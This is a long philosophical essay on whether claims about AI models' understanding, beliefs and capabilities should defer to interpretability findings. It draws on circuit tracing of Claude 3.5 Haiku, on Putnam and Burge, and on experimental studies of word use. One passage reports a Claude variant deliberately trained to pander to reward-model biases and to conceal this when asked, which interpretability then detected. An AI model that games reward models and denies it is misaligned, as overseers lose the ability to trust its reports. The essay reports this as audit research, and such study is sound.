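# Whether judgements about AI capabilities should defer to interpretability research

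## What would it mean to defer to interpretability research?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained AI models. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce each word through billions of calculations that no programmer wrote, and interpretability researchers look for patterns in those calculations that might explain the model's output. Their findings bear on claims that people outside the field also make about AI, such as that a model understands a subject, believes a statement, wants something, or can do a certain job. People defer to experts on some questions, such as whether a ring is gold. A customer who disagrees with a chemist's sound test of the metal is wrong. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether claims about AI models are like that, and so about whether interpretability research should settle them.

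### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Research on how a language model adds two numbers illustrates the question. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released the previous October. One of them, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), traces how the model reached the correct answer, 95, when given the sum 36+59. The paper describes the steps in terms of features, which are patterns in the model's calculations that researchers have matched to a concept.

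The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths that meet late in the computation. On one path, features represent approximate sizes, so a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a sum near 92. On the other, features represent only last digits, so a 6 and a 9 lead to a 5. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

The last-digit step works like a memorised table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs one. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits, becoming active for 1+4 and for 2+3. Together, those two sums have the same inputs as 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature would also become active for at least one of these wrong sums. The model avoids this error by first using table entries for particular pairs of digits.

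The researchers then tested their account by interfering with the computation. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model confidently gave 98, with the tens digit unchanged and the ones digit that 9+9 would produce. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The evidence that the two paths are separate was stronger, because interfering with one left the other mostly intact.

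In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model for the same sum in an ordinary chat and then asked how it had got the answer. The model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Yet when they traced the 95 in that chat, they found the same features at work as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people write, and learned to do sums by a separate process. They call this a capability without "metacognitive" insight. In a summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic writes more loosely that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies.

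At first sight, the finding has little bearing on whether the model can add. People judged that by its answers before anyone had traced a circuit, and 95 is still the right answer. The finding does weaken the claim that the model knows how it adds, because the main evidence for that claim was the model's own explanation, which the trace contradicts. But people often don't know how they do things either. Anthropic notes in its summary that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

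It is harder to say whether the model understands addition. Its method combines an estimate with a memorised table, which looks like a trick for getting sums right. But Lindsey and colleagues also found that the table entry for 6 and 9 was active in texts that contain no sum. In a list of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helped to predict the year 1995, since the year before the journal's founding was 1959. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. These results can be read as evidence of a collection of shortcuts or of a general operation that the model applies wherever it fits. We can't use the trace to decide between these readings without first saying what understanding requires.

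### What a language model is, and how researchers look inside one

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how such a network handles text. It receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer adjusts these numbers based on the surrounding tokens. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next token, one of these is added to the text, and the process repeats. Training on up to trillions of words gradually adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. A further round of training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, and nobody programs in a method for addition at either stage.

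The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. Most interpretability methods work on activations, and four of these methods recur in the debate about what models understand or believe.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which a model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects after the information about singular and plural was erased from its activations.

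Sparse autoencoders deal with a different obstacle, which is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model stores more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features match something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The method can show which concepts a model's activations break down into on a given input, though the breakdown depends partly on the experimenter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that different settings yield coarser or finer features, and that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between them.

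In circuit tracing, researchers try to link features into a chain of steps. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic teams trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features, and used it to draw a graph for each prompt. Each arrow runs from one feature to another, and its strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. The researchers then pruned the graph until a person could read it. The result is a plausible route from the prompt to the answer, but it remains a hypothesis about the original model because it runs through the substitute.

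Researchers usually test such a hypothesis by steering, which means changing the activations during a run and observing the effect on the output. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A result like this shows that the features affect the output, which a probe alone cannot show.

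Researchers call interpretability work mechanistic when it seeks the causes of a model's outputs, but the label's meaning varies. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four uses in *Mechanistic?*, from a strict one that requires causal evidence to a loose one that covers the whole field. How far to trust the methods is a separate question, and Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

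### Four kinds of claim

People who argue about what is "really" going on in a model may be arguing about different questions, and evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

Some claims are about what a model represents. For example, the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the last digit of a sum means that something inside the model stands for that digit and helps produce the answer. This seems to be a claim about the model's inner workings, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish it without at least forming a view of them.

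Claims that a model understands a subject are stronger, because they usually imply that it grasps how the parts of the subject fit together and can apply that grasp to new cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, bases its case for understanding on a network that stopped relying on memorised sums and learned a general rule for them. The paper describes this as showing the "hallmarks of principled understanding". A critic could accept all the experimental details and still reject that description.

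Philosophers call believing and intending propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition (something that can be true or false). Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding the right concepts inside a model is not enough to show that it has a particular attitude. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't show what role it plays in the model. The model could take "Australians are unsuccessful" to be true, aim to make it true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. A feature list that omits this role would leave out the more important information for a safety team.

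The final kind of claim concerns capability, meaning what a model can reliably do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so unprompted. To find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers, a tester could run all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and count the right answers, without looking inside the model. Few capabilities allow such a complete test, however, and Millière and Buckner warn that a score is only defeasible evidence of competence. A model may pass because the test questions were in its training data or because it exploits a superficial cue, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill. How the model works is therefore relevant to predicting how it will do on untested cases.

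### Three kinds of deference

Deferring to interpretability research could mean letting its findings determine what our words apply to, how we answer our questions, or what we do.

In conceptual deference, a speaker uses a word in a way that lets experts' findings determine what it applies to, even against her own judgement. Someone who has called a lump of pyrite "gold" will normally take the word back when a chemist corrects her, because she meant the metal, whatever it turned out to be. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge made this kind of dependence on experts famous in the 1970s. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) comes close to extending it to AI by arguing that attributions of understanding to AI models are fundamentally claims about how the models are organised internally.

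Epistemic deference, the more familiar kind, means accepting the experts' answer because they are better placed to find it, regardless of what determines the word's meaning. People don't need meteorology to know what "rain" means, but most still do well to believe the forecast.

Practical deference means letting experts' findings decide an action, such as whether a company releases a model.

A person can defer in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose a teacher choosing a tutoring program thinks that whether it understands fractions depends entirely on how it works inside. She defers conceptually. But she has read that circuit tracing gives a satisfying picture for only a minority of prompts, so she thinks researchers' tools are not yet good enough for her to believe what they say about this program.

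An auditor might take the opposite view, that having a goal is just behaving in a certain settled way across many situations. No discovery about a model's insides could then determine what he means by "goal", but he may still trust interpretability researchers. Anthropic once trained a variant of Claude to pander to known biases in reward models, the auxiliary models that score answers during training, and to keep quiet about it when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 of the chat-formatted prompts they tried, but in only one of the same short texts without the chat format. The auditor can treat the feature's activity as an early sign of how the model will behave, and a better one than the model's own denials, without accepting that the feature is the goal.

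Epistemic deference (believing the findings) and practical deference (acting on them) can also occur separately. Lindsey and colleagues stand by their findings but caution against exaggerating how ready their methods are for safety audits, because the methods may well miss the computation that matters. A company board could therefore believe everything in an interpretability report without accepting it as grounds for releasing a model. The board could also adopt a rule that any sign of a hidden goal delays a release, even if it expected most such signs to be false alarms, because it judged a delay less harmful than a missed danger.

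### Why it matters which kind is at issue

Safety decisions are the most pressing case. As Chalmers notes, a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, and developers need to know which they have. They can observe a model's behaviour only in the situations they think to create, which is one reason to look inside it. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires a functional understanding of how a trained system works as a whole, which piecemeal explanations do not supply. If they are right, even a sound finding about one circuit is a weak basis for releasing a model. Developers could also hold back a harmless model if they mistake its representation of a harmful act for an intention to commit it, since a model that refuses dangerous requests presumably has to represent the danger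 too.

It is hard for the public to defer to researchers because people already describe chatbots as thinking, knowing and wanting, without having consulted them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats this everyday talk as defeasible evidence of what the mental words mean. On that view, a researcher who announces that no model believes anything may have misunderstood the word "believe", and users need not defer. The wording of research summaries can also mislead the public. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's explanation of how it adds did not match its computation. A reader told that Claude is "unaware" of how it adds could easily think the experiment examined consciousness, which it did not.

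How people ought to treat AI systems may depend on the same choice. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, ask what people owe to language models, if anything, alongside how to steer them and when to trust them. They propose grounding interpretability in careful studies of behaviour across realistic settings. Suppose that obligations to a system depend on whether it has desires. If having a desire depends on inner organisation, a user's impression after months of conversation is weak evidence against a contrary laboratory finding. If it depends on how the system behaves, those conversations are the right kind of evidence, and researchers would have to explain why the laboratory finding should outweigh them.

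## When do ordinary words answer to scientific findings?

The philosophers who made conceptual deference famous used examples such as metals, trees and diseases. They wanted to explain how someone who speaks good English can use a word as she always has and still be wrong about what it applies to. Their explanation fits some words much better than others.

### Gold, elms and the division of linguistic labour

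Most people who wear a gold ring can't tell gold from a good imitation, but they still want the ring to be real gold. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, compared a community to a factory where wearing gold, selling gold and testing gold are different jobs. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only the testers need a method for recognising the metal, because the others can consult them when in doubt. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

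Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet "elm" and "beech" applied to different trees when he used them. If he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have said something false, and a forester could have corrected him. So the ideas in a speaker's head don't determine what his words apply to. Since nothing in Putnam's head separated the two words, the difference had to come from the speakers he relied on.

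Experts can't be the whole explanation, because people talked about water long before there was a science of chemistry. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. The two liquids look and taste the same, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could tell them apart. An English speaker on Earth at that time and his double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts about what each called "water". Even so, Putnam argues, the speaker on Earth was already talking about H2O and his double about XYZ. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that liquid and anything else that is the same liquid, and finding out what else qualifies may take a great deal of research. On this account, chemists discover rather than decide what "water" applies to.

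Putnam argues that people can be wrong to call something gold even if it passes the tests of their time. He considers a piece of metal that Archimedes would have taken for gold but that a modern laboratory could easily tell apart from it. A sceptic might reply that "gold" in any period means whatever passes the tests of that period, so Archimedes would have been right to call the metal gold. Putnam asks what would have happened if we had run some experiments in front of him. The metal might have separated into two others when it melted, or vaporised at an unusual temperature. Archimedes could have seen that it behaved unlike the other things he called gold, and he would have begun to doubt that it was gold. Putnam thinks he would have agreed with us once we had explained the difference in structure.

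The correction works because Archimedes was already trying to pick out one kind of metal. A person who used "gold" for anything yellow and shiny would have no reason to accept the correction. Putnam's argument therefore depends on a claim about what speakers intend. He concedes that we can't be certain about ancient Greek, but he sees no serious doubt about the corresponding words in present-day English.

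### A patient with arthritis in his thigh

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) applies a similar argument to what people think as well as what their words refer to. Its example is a man who correctly believes that he has had arthritis for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

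Burge then imagines a community where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, which includes the trouble in the man's thigh. The man has the same body, pains and history of hearing and saying the word as before, up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. When he says in this community that he has arthritis in his thigh, he is right.

In the last step, Burge argues that the man in this alternative can't believe that he has arthritis, because his community's word doesn't mean arthritis and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. So the man has different beliefs in the two situations, although everything inside him, considered apart from his community, is the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls the general thesis anti-individualism, which holds that the nature of most mental states that represent something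 depends on more than the individual's own body and other characteristics.

The man in Burge's original story seems to be wrong about arthritis, though one could object that he has a private concept of a disease that can affect thighs as well as joints, so that what he told the doctor was true in his own terms. A man with that concept should have replied that the doctor had misunderstood him. Burge's patient instead accepts that he doesn't have the disease he thought he had, and he goes on looking for another diagnosis. Giving him a private concept would also mean reinterpreting all his correct beliefs about arthritis, which seem to be about the same disease that the doctor treats.

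Philosophers still dispute how much the argument shows. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, maintains that it falls far short of what its proponents have claimed, on either side of the debate about whether thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings. Others question whether the patient misunderstands a word, since he might simply be mistaken about a disease. And when he gives way to the doctor, he might be adopting the doctor's usage just to make himself understood, as a British visitor to America learns to ask for "chips" when she wants crisps, without concluding that she was wrong about crisps. A chatbot user might likewise stop saying "believes" in front of a researcher without thinking it was a mistake.

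Arthritis and gold also differ in what the expert's correction is based on. The doctor corrects the patient without examining his thigh, because she is relying on her knowledge of how informed people use the word. Burge remarks that any dictionary would have told the patient the same. Speakers defer to both the doctor and a metallurgist who rejects a ring, but only the metallurgist's correction depends on a scientific finding about the object in question.

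### Tomatoes, whales, tables and submarines

In 1886 the Nix family's New York firm imported tomatoes. American law taxed imported vegetables but let most fruit in free, so the importers sued the customs collector, Edward Hedden, to recover the duty. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruits, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. It still ruled for the collector, because in ordinary speech these are all vegetables, which people eat with the main part of dinner and not as dessert.

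Nobody in the case disputed the botany, but the justices held that Congress had used the words in their everyday sense, which botany didn't determine. The justices were interpreting a tariff, so the ruling is only indirect evidence of how people use "fruit" at home. But it does show that a word can have a good scientific use without scientists having the final say over its ordinary use.

In *Maurice v. Judd* (1818), a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. The state required inspection of fish oil, and James Maurice, an inspector, sued the merchant Samuel Judd over uninspected casks of whale oil. Samuel Latham Mitchill, a leading naturalist, testified that a whale is not a fish, but the jury took about fifteen minutes to find for the inspector. Most English speakers today would side with Mitchill. Perhaps the jurors were wrong about whales, or perhaps "fish" in 1818 covered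 more or less any animal that lived and swam in the sea, and its meaning later changed.

In "Are Whales Fish?" (1999), the philosopher John Dupré questions the familiar story that zoologists simply discovered that whales are not fish. "Fish" doesn't name a single group in modern classification. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so any branch of the evolutionary tree that contained all the fish would also contain the mammals, including whales. Dupré thinks everyday categories serve many purposes and need not match scientific ones. If he is right, biology alone did not require anyone to stop calling whales fish. People came to defer to biologists anyway, perhaps because schools taught them to. Putnam allows for such changes, since he expects the division of linguistic labour to cover more words as science grows.

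The word "solid" raises the question of whether a scientific finding contradicts ordinary usage at all. In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), the physicist Arthur Eddington wrote that he had two tables. One was the familiar, substantial object, and the other was the table of physics, which is mostly empty space with many electric charges rushing about in it. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937) that we learn the word "solid" from things like tables, so if a table isn't solid, we no longer know what it would mean for anything to be solid.

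Her reply does not dispute the physics. Anyone who assumed that a solid object is packed with matter all the way through should give up that assumption, because physicists have found that no table is like that. But the table still holds up the plates, and physicists can now explain why. Their finding corrects a theory that people may have had about solid things, without changing which things are solid.

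In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared the question of whether computers can think to the question of whether submarines can swim, and found neither very interesting. Shevlin (2026) points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that English speakers apply "swim" only to certain ways of moving through water, but apply "fly" to birds, aeroplanes, helicopters and rockets. This difference doesn't matter in fluid mechanics. An engineer could know everything about how a submarine moves and still have to ask other English speakers whether it swims.

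Shevlin largely agrees that such quirks of usage do little to show what an AI system can do, but he thinks they still matter when people want to know whether an everyday word applies. For example, a person who asks whether her AI companion understands her may not be satisfied with a technical report on its design. He also proposes that some mental words are more like "swim" and others more like "fly".

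### What people say when psychologists ask them

Putnam relied on his own sense of what speakers would say. Psychologists have since asked speakers themselves, beginning with the word "water". In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) ran four experiments with 159 undergraduates, who judged how much H2O various liquids contain. If people call a liquid "water" because of its H2O, they should think that the liquids they call water contain more H2O than other liquids do. But Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that Malt's participants put tea, which people don't call water, at 91 percent H2O and salt water at only 83 percent.

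Malt found signs that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people count it as water. Her results suggested that the word may have a strict sense, which fits the chemistry, and a looser everyday sense that covers mixtures. This is evidence against a simple rule that water is whatever contains enough H2O. It is less clearly a problem for Putnam, who had already said that impurities matter in some conversations and not in others. People's judgements about how much H2O is in tea also don't show what they would say if a chemist corrected them.

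Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1994), in *On the Psychological Basis for Rigid Designation*, used examples closer to Putnam's own. They had 37 students in London read stories about surprising discoveries, using the words "cat", "water", "tiger", "gold", "bronze", "lemon" and "oak". In one story, a vet finds that your pet cat, Tibby, is a robot controlled from Mars, although other cats are mammals. In another, scientists find that all cats are robots of this kind. According to Putnam's theory, Tibby isn't a cat in the first story, because she lacks the nature that cats share, but she is a cat in the second, because "cat" refers to whatever those animals turn out to be.

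The students marked a series of statements true or false. For the stories about a single odd specimen, the theory predicts that they would reject statements like "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" for all seven words, but they accepted them for 3.6 words on average. It also predicts that they would accept the opposite statements, such as "Tibby is not a cat", for all seven words, but they accepted them for 4.5 on average. In about a fifth of cases, a student accepted both statements or rejected both. The students' answers were closer to the theory in the stories about whole kinds, although they accepted statements like "Tibby is not a cat" for 1.6 words on average when the theory predicts none.

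The strangeness of the stories does not seem to explain the students' contradictory answers. Braisby and colleagues report that the students rated the task as neither easy nor difficult, and that they answered much more consistently when the scientists in the story discovered something less fundamental, such as that parasites in cats' fur make the miaowing noise. The researchers think the contradictions arise because the sense of a word shifts with context. In a later paper, Braisby and colleagues conclude that ordinary word use does not vindicate essentialism, the view that a hidden nature determines what belongs to a kind.

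Classifying things by their hidden structure is different from accepting an expert's classification. In *Deference in Categorisation* (2001), Braisby noted that researchers had hardly examined whether people defer to the appropriate experts, even though essentialism implies that they should. He then tested this with chemical substances in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (2003). The first experiment identified borderline cases, and the next two found limited deference to experts and some deference to non-experts. Some of the apparent deference to experts may therefore be a general willingness to go along with others.

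Tobia and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had forced people to choose between two answers when they wanted to give both. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about a Twin Earth version of water, gold or tigers. In half of the stories, the thing looked and behaved like the real one but had a different inner make-up. In the other half, it also looked and behaved differently. Participants could say that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, was not truly a member at all.

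| Lookalike with a different inner make-up | Is one in one sense, not in another | Is one | Is not one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only about a quarter of participants gave Putnam's answer for water. The answer that combined two senses was long and carefully phrased, so some people may have chosen it as a compromise. We can check this against the other half of the stories, in which the thing also looked different. There, only 15 to 25 percent chose the combined answer, and 69 to 81 percent said flatly that the thing was not a member of the kind.

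In a second version of the experiment, Tobia and colleagues asked 182 people to rate the two senses separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For the lookalikes, people's agreement that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind averaged 4.7, and their agreement that there is a sense in which it ultimately doesn't averaged 4.4. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4. The researchers suggest that context brings out one sense or the other. For example, a chemist who asks for a 12-millilitre sample of water cares about its composition, while a mother who tells her child not to play in the water does not.

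These findings weaken the claim that scientific structure alone determines what ordinary speakers mean by "water" or "gold", but they don't show that structure is irrelevant. Many participants recognised a sense in which structure is decisive, and the wording they accepted linked that sense to what the thing truly is.

### Four conditions for deference

Four conditions would explain why people ought to defer on some words and not on others:

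- Speakers use the word with the intention of tracking a hidden nature.
- The things they apply it to do have a hidden nature in common.
- A recognised body of experts studies that nature.
- Speakers would give way if those experts corrected them.

The conditions about intention and hidden nature come from Putnam. So does the condition about experts, although he requires only that some speakers can recognise the kind, which is weaker than requiring an established body of experts. Giving way features in Burge's story of the patient and in Putnam's treatment of Archimedes, but neither philosopher makes it a separate condition. The checklist as a whole is a reconstruction from their examples.

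Someone who buys a gold ring clearly intends "gold" to refer to a metal with a particular hidden nature. If the jeweller sells her gilded brass, she has grounds for complaint, even if she would never have noticed the difference. A cook who asks for vegetables for a soup has no grounds for complaint when someone brings her tomatoes, even though they are botanically fruits, because she wants something with a certain flavour and a certain place in a meal.

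Speakers' intentions aren't always so clear. Putnam borrows from the philosopher Rogers Albritton a story in which we discover that pencils are living organisms, with nerves and offspring. He thinks we could say that pencils had turned out to be organisms, which suggests that even "pencil" refers to whatever those things really are. But he grants that we might instead say that there are no pencils, if we had been using the word for anything that fits a loose description. Our everyday use of the word doesn't settle which we should say. Speakers may have no settled intention for a word like this until a surprising case forces them to form one.

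Gold is a natural kind because all gold shares a hidden nature. Putnam (1970), in *Is semantics possible?*, describes natural kinds as classes whose usual distinguishing features are held together or explained by "deep-lying mechanisms". Every gold atom has 79 protons, and this ultimately explains the metal's colour, weight and resistance to tarnish. Botanists can also settle whether something is a tomato, because tomato plants belong to a single species. They can settle whether it is a fruit too, since they define a fruit as, roughly, the part of a plant that develops from the flower's ovary and contains the seeds. But they have no such definition of a vegetable, so even a speaker who wanted to defer to botany about vegetables would find no answer. Carrots are roots, spinach is leaves, and no structure unites them with tomatoes.

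Researchers sometimes look for a shared nature and find several. Putnam notes that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions but much the same texture. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turn out to have a single underlying cause, while cases of others share only a set of symptoms. Putnam says that if things share no hidden structure, their superficial features determine what the word applies to. Speakers may therefore intend to defer to experts and later learn from them that the things they were naming have no hidden structure in common.

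Gold easily meets the condition about experts, since assayers and chemists have reliable tests and agree on what they are testing for. Botanists are the experts on whether a tomato is a fruit, but the experts on whether it is a vegetable, if there are any, are probably cooks or grocers. The condition can also fail within science. In a 2023 study that *Experimental philosophy of science* discusses, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery asked psychologists and neuroscientists about an invented brain-imaging experiment. The scientists gave fairly definite answers on whether a neuron "responds to" faces, but their answers were closer to the middle of the scale on whether its activity "represents" faces. Favela and Machery concluded that brain scientists should reform the concept of representation or give it up.

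*Experimental philosophy of science* calls that conclusion too hasty, because scientific concepts do more than sort things into categories. People who study disinformation have borrowed useful models from the study of viruses, even though disinformation isn't literally a virus. The concept of "representation" may be useful in brain science in the same way. But a concept's usefulness in research doesn't give researchers authority over which things fall under it. If they are unsure what counts as a representation, they are poorly placed to correct anyone else's use of the word. This matters for interpretability research because its findings are often about what a model represents.

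Whether a word applies to something can also depend on that thing's hidden nature before anyone is able to study it. If Putnam is right about 1750, people then could be wrong about whether something was water, even though nobody could correct them. Similarly, whether a word applies to something inside an AI model could depend on facts that interpretability researchers can't yet establish. Their failure so far wouldn't show that users' impressions determine whether the word applies.

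Experiments can test willingness to give way more directly than the other conditions, and the results are mixed even for gold. People normally stop calling pyrite gold when a chemist corrects them, but when Tobia and colleagues asked people about a gold lookalike, 68 percent thought there was also a sense in which it was gold. People often accept a botanist's correction about tomatoes without giving up their own usage. Tobia and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants agreed both that tomatoes are in a sense vegetables and that in a sense they are not really vegetables, which suggests that they defer to botanists about only one sense of the word.

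Even where a word meets all four conditions, experts may not be able to settle every dispute about it. Two liquids count as the same if they share their important properties, and Putnam says that which properties are important depends on people's interests. A liquid's composition usually matters most, but not always, and he allows that someone using XYZ as water might call it water. A chemist can tell a thirsty visitor to Twin Earth that the liquid in her glass is not H2O, but chemistry can't settle whether that is a reason not to call it water when she asks for another glass.

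## Do words for mental states answer to findings about what goes on inside?

In the 1980s philosophers argued about whether brain research could show that nobody believes anything. The dispute was about folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do in terms of their beliefs, desires and intentions. Many philosophers thought of this practice as a rough theory of the mind, which could turn out to be false. But brain research could refute it only if people who talk about beliefs are making some claim about what is inside the believer's head.

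### A network that stores facts about dogs, cats and fish

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that people do make such a claim. They concluded that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. They thought it was too early to tell whether memory does work that way. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs could therefore take the argument as a reason to doubt that it does.

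They begin with what people take for granted about beliefs. Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This description makes sense, which suggests that people think of beliefs as separate items that someone can gain or lose one at a time.

People also assume that a belief can influence someone's thinking or behaviour on one occasion and not on another. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we normally assume that one of these answers is correct. Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the view that beliefs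 are separate states, each with its own content, that help to cause behaviour and other beliefs.

They then built a network that stores facts without having any such states. Each input was a row of 16 ones and zeros, eight for an animal and eight for a property, so one row stood for "dogs have fur" and another for "fish have legs". The inputs fed into four hidden units, which fed into a single output unit. The researchers trained the network on ten true and six false statements until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also responded correctly to two statements it had not been trained on, "cats have legs" (true) and "cats have scales" (false).

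No part of this network corresponds to the single fact that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many connections, which also contribute to many other answers. So Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact about dogs' fur played a part in an answer about cats.

They also trained a second network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added fact. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But at the level of units and connections, these networks share nothing that a scientist could build a general law on. If brains were like this, the people who believe that dogs have fur would not form a real psychological group.

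Some critics proposed that the missing beliefs were patterns of activity in the four hidden units, since each statement produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. Other critics proposed that the beliefs were the network's lasting dispositions to produce these patterns. But all these dispositions depend on the same connections, so one can't be active without the others, whereas one of Clouseau's beliefs can be active while another is not.

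Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the network might store each fact separately in a way nobody had noticed. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, and someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. If a network turned out to work like this, their argument would be seriously weakened, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that this was likely.

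Interpretability researchers now look for this kind of hidden order in much larger networks. Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model, so it does make sense to ask whether "Texas" played a part in the original answer. But "Texas" is a concept, not a belief about Texas, and its features are active only while the model processes the prompt. To answer Ramsey and colleagues fully, researchers would have to find a stored fact that they can change without changing other stored facts, and that contributes to some answers but not others.

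### Could there be beliefs even if people are wrong about them?

If brains do store facts as this network does, people are wrong about how beliefs work, but it might not follow that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, as Ramsey and colleagues point out, and hardly anyone infers that the planets he described don't exist. But chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and when Lavoisier explained it by oxygen instead, they concluded that phlogiston didn't exist, rather than that it had turned out to be oxygen.

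Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart. They suggest asking how deeply the things in the old theory differ from anything in the new one, and admit the answer is a judgement call.

The philosopher William Lycan made the opposite judgement about belief. He expected the word to refer to an inner, information-carrying state that only a mature psychology would describe properly, and he was prepared to find that common sense was wrong about most of its properties. This is conceptual deference of the kind Putnam described for gold. Ramsey and colleagues objected that anyone so tolerant should also say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Two people could therefore defer to science about what beliefs are, agree about every finding, and still disagree about whether scientists had discovered what belief is or that it doesn't exist.

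In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan questions the argument in a different way. Quantum physics doesn't mention tables and chairs, but this doesn't imply that there are none. Likewise, a theory of the brain might leave out beliefs without showing that nobody has any. Her comparison is convincing if "belief", like "table", can apply to things with very different underlying structures, but Ramsey and colleagues think that people have beliefs only if their internal workings meet substantial conditions.

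### Beliefs that would survive almost any discovery

*In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit 1990) argues that folk psychology is a purely functional theory, meaning that it describes mental states only by what they do. On this theory, the belief that it is raining is roughly whatever state people enter when they see rain and that makes them pick up an umbrella if they want to stay dry. The state could be spread over millions of connections and still be a belief.

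Folk psychology is false of many things even on this view. Jackson and Pettit give the example of the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires because it does not fit the theory. But they think the evidence that people fit it is especially strong, because the theory is only about function. Every day we see people perceive, learn and act as it describes, so we don't need to examine their brains to check.

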